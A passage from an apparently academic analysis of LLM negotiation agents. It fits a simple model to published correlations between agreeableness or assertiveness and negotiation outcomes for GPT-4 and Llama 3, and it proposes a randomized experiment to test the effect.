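Huang and Hadfi's GPT-4 agents fit this pattern. The correlations for agreeableness, 0.262 for sellers and 0.056 for buyers, can serve as rough estimates of s and b. The ratio b/s is then about 0.21, so the buyer's sign flips if agents respond to the other side's toughness more than about a fifth as strongly as they express their own. Setting r to about 0.63 reproduces the ratio of the two published values, +0.23 and −0.11.

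This calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. Agreeableness is a rough substitute for toughness, and r is chosen to fit the result. But researchers could check the model's prediction for Llama 3. The two correlations are nearly equal there, so the same value of r should make assertiveness look good for buyers as well as sellers.

Researchers could test the effect of assertiveness more directly by assigning it at random to otherwise identical agents. They would give both sides the same product description and matching instructions, and let the buyer name the first price in half of the negotiations. If assertive buyers still paid more than gentle ones, assertiveness itself would be costing them money.
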